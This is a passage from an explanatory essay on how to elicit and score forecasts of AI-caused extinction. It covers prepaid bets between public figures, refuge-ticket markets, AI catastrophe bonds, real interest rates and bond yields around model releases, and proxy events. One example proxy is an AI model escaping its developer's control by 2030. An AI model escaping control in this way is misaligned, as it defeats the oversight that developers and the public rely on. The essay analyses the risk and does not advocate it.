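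This prediction is hard to test, because a person who sincerely believes the risk is high will also insist that she means it. Karger and colleagues' practical argument is better. Suppose politicians ignore any risk below 1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% could get their attention by reporting 2%, but the researchers would rather teach politicians to take 0.5% seriously. Politicians who learn that forecasters inflate their numbers have a reason to discount the next warning too.

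A skewed rule can preserve information if everyone knows the skew. If the regulator can always pay, and multiplies the Brier penalty by ten when the catastrophe happens, the reporter does best by multiplying her odds by ten. A belief of 1% becomes a report of 9.2%, and a belief of 5% becomes 34%. A policymaker who knows about the factor of ten can convert the reports back into her beliefs.

The skew does nothing for extinction, because the larger penalty falls due only after everyone is dead. To get a report above zero, the regulator would have to pay for higher numbers while people are alive, which would give the reporter the same financial stake in a high number as selling books about the danger. With k at $1 million, a payment of $950 per percentage point would make someone who believes the risk is 5% report 5%, but someone who believes it is 1% would report 4.8%. The regulator would already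 have to know what the reporter believes to choose a payment that makes her report honestly.

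## Bets that pay out before the catastrophe

Someone who expects the world to end can't collect on a bet afterwards, but she can be paid in advance. In a prepaid bet, a sceptic gives the believer money now, and she pays him back with something extra if the catastrophe hasn't happened by an agreed date. If it has happened, she owes nothing, so the bet never requires a payment after the catastrophe.

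The best-known bet of this kind is between Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the published terms (Caplan 2017), the world has ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. The bet passes to both men's heirs, but Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

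### The odds each side should accept

Let p be the believer's probability of catastrophe before the deadline, and r the number of dollars she must repay for each dollar she receives. She gets $1 for certain and expects to repay (1 − p)r, so, ignoring interest, she gains if r is below

1/(1 − p)

If she puts the risk at 20%, she will repay up to $1.25. If the sceptic puts it at 1%, he will accept no less than $1.01 by the same formula. Any repayment between those two figures leaves both expecting a profit. If they settle on $1.20, an observer learns that she puts the risk above 17% and he puts it below. By that reasoning, Yudkowsky's promise to repay double would mean that he put the risk above 50%.

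Interest changes this. Suppose the sceptic can earn 4% a year after inflation, and the bet runs for ten years. He could turn his dollar into $1.48 by investing it, so he wants a repayment of at least $1.48. He doesn't need to raise this to $1.50 to cover the 1% risk he sees of a catastrophe, because the bet and the investment both pay only if the world survives. If he put the risk at 50% and was going to save the money anyway, he would still ask for $1.48.

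Caplan said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

### A bet or a loan

The believer's risk cancels out in the same way if she invests the money. Her dollar grows to $1.48 if the world survives, and after an extinction she has nothing whether or not she made the bet. She therefore accepts any repayment up to $1.48 and refuses anything higher, whether she puts the risk at 1% or 90%. The sceptic wants at least $1.48, so they can agree only on the terms of an ordinary loan at 4%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan.

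The bet can reveal her belief only if she spends the money before the deadline, because then she enjoys it whatever happens and repays it only if the world survives. But her limit also depends on how impatient she is to spend.

| Believer's probability of catastrophe | Most she will repay if she invests the $1 at 4% | If she spends it, and values money equally now and in ten years | If she spends it, and would pay 4% interest to have it sooner |
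|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.48 | $1.01 | $1.50 |
| 20% | $1.48 | $1.25 | $1.85 |
| 50% | $1.48 | $2.00 | $2.96 |
| 90% | $1.48 | $10.00 | $14.80 |

A patient believer will agree to repay $1.48 only if she puts the risk above 32%, so at 20% she and the sceptic can't make a deal. A patient believer who agrees to repay $1.60 must put the risk above 37.5%, but an impatient one might put it as low as 7.5%. If a bank will lend to her at 4%, a believer has no reason to promise anyone $1.60, however worried she is, so the bet tests her belief only when she has no cheaper way to get money to spend.

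*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) argues that people who took AI pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but a much weaker one to someone who puts the risk at 20% over ten years. On a ten-year loan at 4%, she would expect to repay $1.18 per dollar borrowed instead of $1.48, equivalent to borrowing at 1.7%, but she would still have an 80% chance of having to repay the whole debt.

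### Default and collateral

In 2024 Vasco Grilo made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn. Grilo puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, while Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and would probably be fatal. Under the terms given in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

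Grilo's main worry was that Colbourn would default. He expected shares to return 5% a year, so each euro he paid Colbourn would otherwise have grown to €1.20 by the time Colbourn had to repay him. Colbourn promised €2 for each euro, so the bet was worth taking if Grilo expected to receive at least 60% of that, and he expected 90%.

Someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe may not repay the money if it doesn't happen. One commenter argued that somebody who is nearly sure the world will end within four years should spend everything and worry about her reputation only if she survives. Sceptics would then have the least reason to trust the people whose bets would be most informative. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at about 60% and valued his reputation more than the money.

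Collateral protects the sceptic, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. If the believer has to lock up $2 to receive $1, she has less to spend before the deadline than if she hadn't bet. A house would be better collateral, because she could live in it until the deadline. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and considered pledging his house, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

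A donor who writes as bruce (2025) tried a different contract, described in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised him $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion people are alive on that date. This deal and Grilo's both cost Colbourn about 21% a year above inflation. Colbourn said he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, but could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%.

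### Other reasons to accept

Colbourn told Grilo's readers that his major motivation was to show how serious he was about the danger. He also thought that a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than one twice as large in 2028. Anyone who agreed could accept the bet even if she expected to repay it in full. Such a person would probably be worried about AI, but we can't tell from the odds how worried.

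Publicity matters most when the stakes are small. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the risk at 20% and accepts Yudkowsky's terms expects to lose $60, which is a cheap way to get people talking about extinction. She would expect to lose $6 million on a $10 million bet with the same terms. Yudkowsky's own reason was partly a joke. He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, hoping the winning streak would continue. He said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the risk.

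Even with larger stakes, money may be worth less to the believer by the time she has to repay it. Adjusting for inflation doesn't account for her becoming richer. Colbourn, for instance, expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. Suppose a believer expects AI to make her so rich that a dollar in 2030 will matter half as much to her as a dollar today. She would then agree to repay up to $2.02 per dollar even if she put the risk of extinction at 1%. Someone who expected no such wealth and put the risk at 50% would have almost the same limit.

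An AI company has a much stronger reason to misstate its beliefs. Suppose a company privately believes that the risk is 20%, and a sceptic offers it $10 million now in exchange for $11 million later. Ignoring interest, the company expects to gain $1.2 million by accepting. But accepting would show the regulator that it puts the risk above 9%, and might cost it a launch worth $1 billion, so it refuses. It might even take the sceptic's side to look confident. If it lends $10 million for ten years and asks for only $10 million back, it gives up at most $4.8 million in interest, which is little compared with the value of the launch it protects.

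### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, looked for something people could trade now that would stay valuable until almost the end of the world. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter hidden in a mine and stocked with years of food and power. Its residents would include forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs. A ticket would give an amateur a place there for a particular period. Speculators could buy tickets years ahead and sell them at a profit if disaster seemed more likely by then.

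Ticket prices would also move with interest rates and general wealth. To correct for this, Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with an equally plain hotel that offers little protection. He would measure the danger by the number of hotel tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket.

Suppose a week in the hotel is worth $100. Traders put the chance of a disaster that week at 1 in 100,000, the refuge raises a guest's chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points, and guests value their lives at $10 million. The protection is worth $50, so one refuge ticket trades for 1.5 hotel tickets. If traders double their estimate of the risk, a refuge ticket trades for two. To infer the probability from the price, an observer has to know how well the refuge works and how much guests would pay to survive a disaster that kills nearly everyone they know.

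Comparing policies is easier. In Hanson's example, some tickets are valid only if the government starts a geoengineering programme by a certain date. Other tickets could be valid only if it doesn't. If a refuge ticket trades for 1.5 hotel tickets with the programme and two without it, traders think the programme makes a serious disaster less likely.

Hanson admits that the refuge's managers might not honour the tickets, but he argues that this would distort the comparison only if they were more likely to refuse under one policy than under another. A commenter on *Refuge Markets* had described such a case, in which the people in power would confiscate the tickets if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations. Prices could then fall just as the danger rose. The scheme would also need a subsidy, because ticket sales wouldn't pay for the refuges.

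The tickets solve the payment problem only for disasters that the refuge would withstand. If a hostile AI could break into every refuge, a ticket would be worth no more than a hotel stay, even if traders thought the AI would probably kill everyone. Suppose one policy carries a 1% chance of a disaster that people in refuges survive, and another carries a 0.1% chance of such a disaster but a 10% chance of one that nobody survives. Ticket prices would make the second policy look safer.

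### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to collect money before a hurricane or an earthquake. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. A separate legal entity would sell the bonds to investors and keep their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster occurred, such as a severe AI-run cyberattack on the power grid, the entity would use the money to cover the damage, so victims wouldn't have to rely on the developer staying solvent. If no such disaster occurred, it would return the money to the investors.

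Developers with worse safety practices, as measured by an independent index, would pay a higher coupon. This could influence a chief executive who plans to leave before any accident happens. Trout (2025) makes the same point about insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that higher premiums make managers face future costs now.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors usually demand several times their expected loss because they dislike uncertainty, so Reti and Weil add four to six times the 2%, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

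The coupon would be a rough guide to what investors believe. In past catastrophe bonds, it covered the expected loss plus an extra payment of about two to five times that loss, so a 10% coupon could mean an expected loss of anywhere from 1.7% to 3.3%. Reti and Weil add that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because the terms were vague, or because an AI disaster would hit their technology shares at the same time. A later article in AI Frontiers points to the lack of historical data on losses. An absence of sales can also reveal little about the risk itself. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reports that no cyber catastrophe bonds had reached the main institutional market in 2026 by early September, and attributes this to wider conditions in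 insurance.

Even survivable disasters could be far too large for these bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) consider a catastrophe that does about $100 billion in direct damage, and $5 billion would cover a twentieth of that. They expect risks on that scale to need other arrangements too, possibly including government backstops.

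*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for the harms of present-day AI and leaves existential threats aside. That limit is sensible because an extinction would leave no victims to compensate. Investors also wouldn't demand a higher coupon for that risk, since they would lose everything whether they held AI bonds or government bonds.

The coupon could fall as AI became more dangerous. Suppose investors expect a 2% chance each year of a disaster in which they would lose all their money, and demand a 10% coupon. If they come to believe that half of these disasters would kill everyone, the chance of a loss that matters to them drops to about 1%, and they accept a coupon of about 5%. Reti and Weil expect the safety index to also reduce the risk of extinction, which is plausible where the same precautions prevent both kinds of disaster. But the pressure on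 developers would then come from the people who compile the index, because investors would have no financial reason to care about extinction.

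## Interest rates and asset prices as a forecast of catastrophe

Investors who fear extinction have a reason to spend their money instead of buying bonds, even though they have no reason to prefer government bonds to AI bonds. If enough people spent instead of lending, borrowers would struggle to find lenders, and interest rates would rise throughout the economy. The real interest rate (the rate above inflation) may therefore contain a forecast of catastrophe. Nobody has to settle this forecast, because people who act on their fears enjoy the extra spending before anything happens.

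### How a risk of extinction raises interest rates

Suppose a saver can either spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate of r. She is impatient, so even if nothing else changed she would want 1 + ρ dollars next year for each dollar she gives up now. She also expects to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to her. If her spending grows at a rate g, each extra dollar will be worth 1/(1 + g)^γ as much, where γ measures how strongly she dislikes uneven spending. (If γ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar.) And with probability h, the yearly hazard of extinction, she won't be alive to spend the money. Lending is exactly worthwhile when

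1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

When all of these rates are small, this is approximately

r = ρ + γg + h

If the market rate is lower than this, she saves less and spends more. When many people do the same, borrowers have to raise the rates they offer until saving is worthwhile again.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% a year and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. An extinction risk of 3% a year raises the rate to 6%, but so does growth of 5% a year with no extinction risk.

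A lender who expects to lose everything with probability h asks for a higher interest rate, so her belief affects the price even though she, like a forecaster, can't collect if the catastrophe kills her.

### Distant AI or mistaken markets

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and developed it in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They assume the economy will grow by 30% a year if it goes well, and everyone will die if it goes badly. People who expect either outcome have little reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors think transformative AI is near.

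Real interest rates weren't high when Chow and colleagues checked. At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which meant that buyers accepted getting back less than they lent, after inflation.

To work out what rates should have been, they used a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year from 2037. They assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. Their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's forecast.

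| Chance of transformative AI that investors expect | Increase in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Even without AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, when the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute this error to the model's simplicity and rely on the differences between forecasts instead of the levels. That is reasonable for the last two rows, because real rates in their data had never gone above 5%, but less convincing for the first two, where the predicted increase is smaller than the model's error.

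Chow and colleagues offer two readings of the low rates. Markets may be right that transformative AI is decades away, in which case people who expect it soon should reconsider, or they may be wrong, in which case those people could make money by betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues lean towards the first reading because they find it hard to believe that investors would leave so much money unclaimed. They estimate that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government bonds.

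### Do higher expectations of growth raise rates?

The rule is standard in economics textbooks, but economists had found only weak evidence for it. Chow and colleagues think this was a measurement problem. Most earlier researchers estimated expected inflation from past inflation and subtracted it from ordinary interest rates. Inflation-linked bonds make that estimate unnecessary because their payments rise with prices.

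Using these bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data start in 1985 at the earliest, and the periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on their graphs.

They also used surveys of professional forecasters, who predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. To include many more countries, they also calculated real rates by subtracting the forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond rates, which gave a figure of only 0.19. Comparing changes over time gave an average of 0.53.

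These estimates are all positive, as the rule predicts. But expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in how rates changed, and often just 1% or 2%, so most movements in real rates have other causes. The estimates also suggest that γ is closer to 0.5 than to 1. If so, a jump in growth from 2% to 5% would raise rates by about 1.5 points instead of 3.

These figures don't measure the effect of h. No country has had a known change in its extinction risk, so the evidence has to come from people who learn something about their own chances of dying.

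### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Some people might respond to a probable catastrophe by planning only for the futures in which they survive, as a losing card player plays as though the card she needs will turn up. They would keep saving, and interest rates would stay low however frightened they were. Caplan's remark that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively is consistent with this behavior.

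Evidence on individual mortality suggests that people save less and invest less in education when they expect shorter lives. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives and led them to save more and spend more on education. In the US, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Americans who are pessimistic about how long they will live also save less, even after allowing for income and attitudes to risk.

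The prospect of extinction might discourage saving more than an ordinary illness does, because a sick person can still leave money to her children. But a diagnosis is much more definite than a forecast about AI, and many people who say that AI could kill everyone may never have considered what that means for their pension.

The nearest thing to evidence about a shared danger comes from the Cold War, and it is mixed. The forum post cites a few papers in which people who feared nuclear war more saved less. The later paper reports that more fear went with more saving in American surveys, but that across 19 rich countries, the more fearful ones saved less. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and people who expect to survive a disaster have good reason to save for it. Fear of a survivable war could therefore lower interest rates while fear of extinction raised them.

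### Doom and boom look alike

Even if people respond exactly as the rule says, we could not tell from a high interest rate whether they expected to die or get rich. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from zero to 100%, the 30-year rate in their model rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The two outcomes have nearly the same effect because an extra dollar is almost worthless in both. If AI arrives in year 15 and the economy then grows by 30% a year, people will be about 51 times as rich by year 30. With γ at 1, a dollar saved for that year is worth about a fiftieth of what it would have been without the growth. If everyone is dead, it is worth nothing. The difference between the two outcomes matters to a regulator, but it gives a saver little reason to act differently.

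Chow and colleagues explain why share prices don't reliably show whether investors expect extinction or an economic boom. Extinction would ruin AI companies and a boom might enrich them, but share prices could rise or fall in a boom because faster growth would raise both companies' future profits and the interest rate that investors use to value those profits. The company that builds transformative AI might also not be listed on a stock exchange, or a government might seize its profits.

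Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper generated with AI, models people who worry that AI will take away their income and who hold AI shares because those would pay off if it did. They will pay more for the shares than the expected profits justify. A high share price could then reflect fear, though more of losing one's job than of dying.

Some economists doubt that growth affects interest rates as the rule assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, including new goods and changes in relative prices. If AI invents a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, a rich person in 2045 may value an extra dollar as much as she does today, and would have good reason to save for the treatment. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break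 the link between growth and interest rates. A strong concern with status could also break it, because growth that enriches everybody equally doesn't improve anyone's relative position.

Neither exception applies to extinction, because no one would be left to buy the new goods or envy their neighbors. Interest rates would be a better measure of extinction risk if we knew that growth had no effect on them, but the survey evidence suggests that it has some.

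### Who can profit from being right

A few well-informed traders can usually correct a market price, because they can make large profits from everyone else's mistake. Suppose investors see no risk of extinction and the real interest rate is 3%, while one trader believes the risk is 3% a year and the rate should be 6%. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, sells for $41.20. She borrows one and sells it. If other investors come to share her view, the price falls to $17.41, and she can buy the bond back and make almost $24.

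If other people never become frightened, the bond's price rises by 3% a year as its payment date approaches. She earns the same 3% a year on the money from the sale, so she makes no profit. She also makes no profit if the world ends before anyone else notices the danger. She profits only if other people become frightened early enough for her to enjoy the money.

Chow and colleagues reply that a trader who gives this as her reason for not betting must believe that extinction will come almost overnight and that markets won't react to any sign of it. They add that she could borrow money and either spend it at once or give it to AI safety research. Such a loan works like a bet that pays out in advance, since she benefits from the money whether or not market prices ever change to reflect her view.

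That is a good answer for an individual, but it doesn't make the interest rate a reliable forecast. A trader who spots an underpriced share can attract other people's capital and keep buying, whereas someone who borrows to spend is limited by her own credit, as Colbourn was. The interest rate will therefore be closer to a wealth-weighted average of everyone's opinion than to the opinion of the people who know most. If savers with 2% of the wealth believe the hazard is 10% a year and everyone else believes it is zero, the rate rises by roughly 0.2 percentage points.

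### Saving in order to own the machines

People who expect transformative AI might also have a reason to save more. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI replaces all human labor and that the income workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives, so every household tries to own more than the others.

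Bonds don't count towards a household's share in this model, so nobody will hold them unless they pay much more than the ordinary return on capital. Maresca gets a one-year real rate of 9.85% using Cotra's forecast, compared with 3.05% if wealth made no difference to who controls the AI. With forecasts from Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years, the rate is 16.34%. The rates are this high even though the model includes no risk of extinction.

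The model can't be right in detail, because its households begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca calls extreme. It still suggests a useful check. Under the rule, people who fear death or expect a boom save less as rates rise, while people competing to own AI save more. A regulator who saw high rates could look at how much people were saving before concluding that they were afraid.

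Maresca's next paper reached the opposite conclusion about rates. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the return on safe assets could fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. The benefits would go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Everyone else might expect to become poorer and want to save in safe bonds, which would push rates down.

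One economist has published two models of the same technology, one in which it pushes interest rates towards 16% and another in which it pushes them towards zero. Rates might therefore be low even if investors feared extinction, provided the downward effect were strong enough, and the upward effect might make them high even if investors had no such fear.

### Yields around AI model releases

Economists can avoid some of these difficulties by looking at how rates move when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), first circulated as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If good AI models make investors expect either catastrophe or an economic boom, yields (the interest rates that bonds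 pay at their current prices) should rise.

Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for about six weeks after the release. To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes as extreme as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. Over 30 trading days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is much weaker evidence.

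They then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases) around the time of the release. Yields fell clearly around the first group and hardly at all around the second. This makes it more likely that investors were responding to AI and not to something else that happened in the same weeks.

The small number of dates is a reason for caution. One of them is March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date changes the results little, but leaving out certain groups of two or three makes them statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Daniel Björkegren, which found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

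Under the interest-rate rule, a fall in yields means that investors expected slower growth or a lower hazard. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Thirty such reductions in probability add up to 2.93 points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.93% and keep lowering it as AI improved, which is very hard to believe.

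Andrews and Farboodi tested part of this by comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction alone should leave the ratio between their prices unchanged. The ratio changed for bonds with nine or more years to maturity, so a change in that risk can't be the whole explanation.

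They consider several other explanations. AI may shift income away from the people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's second model. It may enrich wealthy people who save most of what they gain. Or it may lead investors to expect higher US tax revenue and therefore safer government debt, although the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases. The study is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how likely they think extinction is.

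### Real rates in late 2026

Long-term real rates have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues first wrote. The 10-year US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had reached 2.36% by mid-July 2026, against a long-term average of 0.99%, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). It was 2.95% in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). The 30-year real rate had risen from 1.6% to 2.66% by April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

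The current 10-year rate can be explained with or without fear of extinction. With growth of 2% and no hazard, the rule gives 3%, which is where the rate now stands. If fear of extinction caused the whole rise in the rate, the implied hazard would be about 1.35% a year, or a 13% chance within ten years, which is close to what Hubinger wrote on X.

Financial journalists have explained the rise without mentioning extinction, but they disagree about its cause. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* points to fears of inflation, which might force the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. South (2026), in *The 30-Year Treasury Hits a 19-Year High*, attributes the rise to four other forces rather than to inflation or the Federal Reserve. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributes it to worries that geopolitical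 turmoil will cause more shortages and price rises. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in 10-year rates since February was in real rates, so inflation by itself can't be the main reason.

Borrowing by AI companies may also explain part of the rise in interest rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice that in 2026. When companies compete for savings on that scale, they raise interest rates for everyone. Halperin, one of the three economists who made the original argument, says in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this is probably already happening. Companies build data centers because they hope for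 large profits, so this part of the rise reflects optimism about AI, if it reflects any view of AI. Heavy government borrowing also raises rates.

We can use the rule to calculate how high the perceived risk of extinction would have to be to noticeably affect the interest rate. The table assumes that everyone holds the stated belief, that the risk is the same every year, and that the rate would otherwise be 3%.

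| What everyone believes about extinction | Yearly hazard | 10-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster in 2022, for AI) | 0.005% | 3.005% |
| 3% by 2100 (median AI expert in 2022, for AI) | 0.04% | 3.04% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 4.05% |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' forecasts would change the interest rate by less than four hundredths of a percentage point. The actual rate rose from 2.63% to 2.91% between November 6 and November 13, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That one-week rise was about seven times as large as the entire effect of the experts' forecast.

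Even a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade would be hard to detect among the other influences on interest rates, especially if only some investors believed in it, but a 50% chance that most investors believed in would be easy to see. Similarly, Halperin thinks today's rates rule out a general expectation of 30% economic growth in the near future, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to infer from them.

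### What a market price can't tell a regulator about one company

A regulator could still use interest rates as a rough outside benchmark. If every AI company reported a negligible risk while real rates climbed to 10% and people stopped saving, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Bond investors have no launch to protect and don't save to influence the regulator. Low rates are weaker evidence that the risk is low, because they show only that the people who hold most wealth aren't acting as though catastrophe is near.

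The benchmark combines every danger. If investors believe that one company creates a hazard of 1% a year, another creates 0.1%, and nuclear war and pandemics together add 0.2%, the rate includes only their total, 1.3%. The regulator can't tell from this which company is more dangerous.

Chow and colleagues mention that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices seem to have identified the firm responsible before anyone had published definitive information. They also recall that the economist Armen Alchian worked out from the share prices of lithium producers that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium. In both cases, traders with a good guess could buy or sell one company's shares and collect their profit afterwards.

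A trader who learns that one AI company's next model will probably kill everyone can't profit by selling that company's shares and buying a competitor's, because extinction would make both worthless. If she expects the model to cause a survivable disaster, the trade makes sense, since the company would have to pay damages and its competitor might gain customers. Share prices can therefore help a regulator assess the risk of survivable disasters in a way that they can't for extinction.

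The company's employees may know things that the market doesn't. Suppose their tests convince them that the hazard is 5% a year, and they spend their savings in response. If they own a thousandth of the wealth that determines interest rates, the rate rises by about 0.005 percentage points. The company might also borrow more, but it would do the same if it expected large profits, so its borrowing doesn't show whether it expects catastrophe or profit.

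Using the benchmark to reward or penalize companies would make matters worse. A regulator could fine each company according to the distance between its report and the hazard inferred from interest rates, without waiting for any outcome. But a company that privately believed the hazard was 5% would do best to report whatever number the regulator had inferred, so the regulator would learn nothing new. Investors also read what companies publish. If a company reports 0.1% and investors believe it, they will keep saving, interest rates will stay low, and the low rates will seem to confirm the report.

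## Scoring nearer events in place of the catastrophe

A regulator can't learn from interest rates which AI company is more dangerous, but he can question each company separately. For instance, he could ask for the probability that an AI model will escape its developer's control by 2030, and score the answer then. The escape is a proxy event, and scoring forecasts of it instead of forecasts of the catastrophe is called proxy resolution. The regulator can observe whether a proxy event happens and pay whoever forecast it well, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. But he wants to know the probability of extinction, which he still has to infer from the probability of the proxy event.

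### What a good proxy needs

A proxy has to resolve soon, and the regulator has to pay soon afterwards, because late payment can make a more worried forecaster report a lower probability. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of an escape, and a 25% chance that an escape would kill everyone before she is paid. Her settlement weight is 0.75 if the escape happens and 1 if it doesn't, so her best report is 15.8%. If another forecaster also believes there is a 20% chance of an escape, but only a 1% chance that it would kill everyone before she is paid, her best report is 19.8%.

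The company must also have no control over the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast, among other things, how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework, so the question had no answer. Nothing indicates that the survey influenced OpenAI, but a regulator would want proxies that a company can't void by changing its own rules.

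Some of the forecasters worried that AI companies would not report high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because such scores would attract scrutiny. They seem to have worried too much, since the best reported score was 82%, above the median forecast of 62%.

Finally, the proxy has to be informative about the catastrophe. Karger and colleagues look for events that would greatly change people's estimates of the catastrophe's probability and have a reasonable chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would make nuclear extinction seem much more likely, but they put the probability of such an attack below 1 in 100,000. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people might have a 1% to 10% chance, but it would hardly change anyone's estimate.

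A precise question can also miss what makes the event important. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven problems in mathematics. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance by 2027 but 40% by 2030. Under the prize rules, a solution can be accepted only when at least two years have passed since publication. That rule prevents disputes about whether a proof is correct, but anyone using the question as a warning of dangerous AI would get the warning at least two years late.

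### The link that nobody can score

Let C be the catastrophe and E the proxy event. The probability of catastrophe is

P(C) = P(C|E) · P(E) + P(C|not E) · P(not E)

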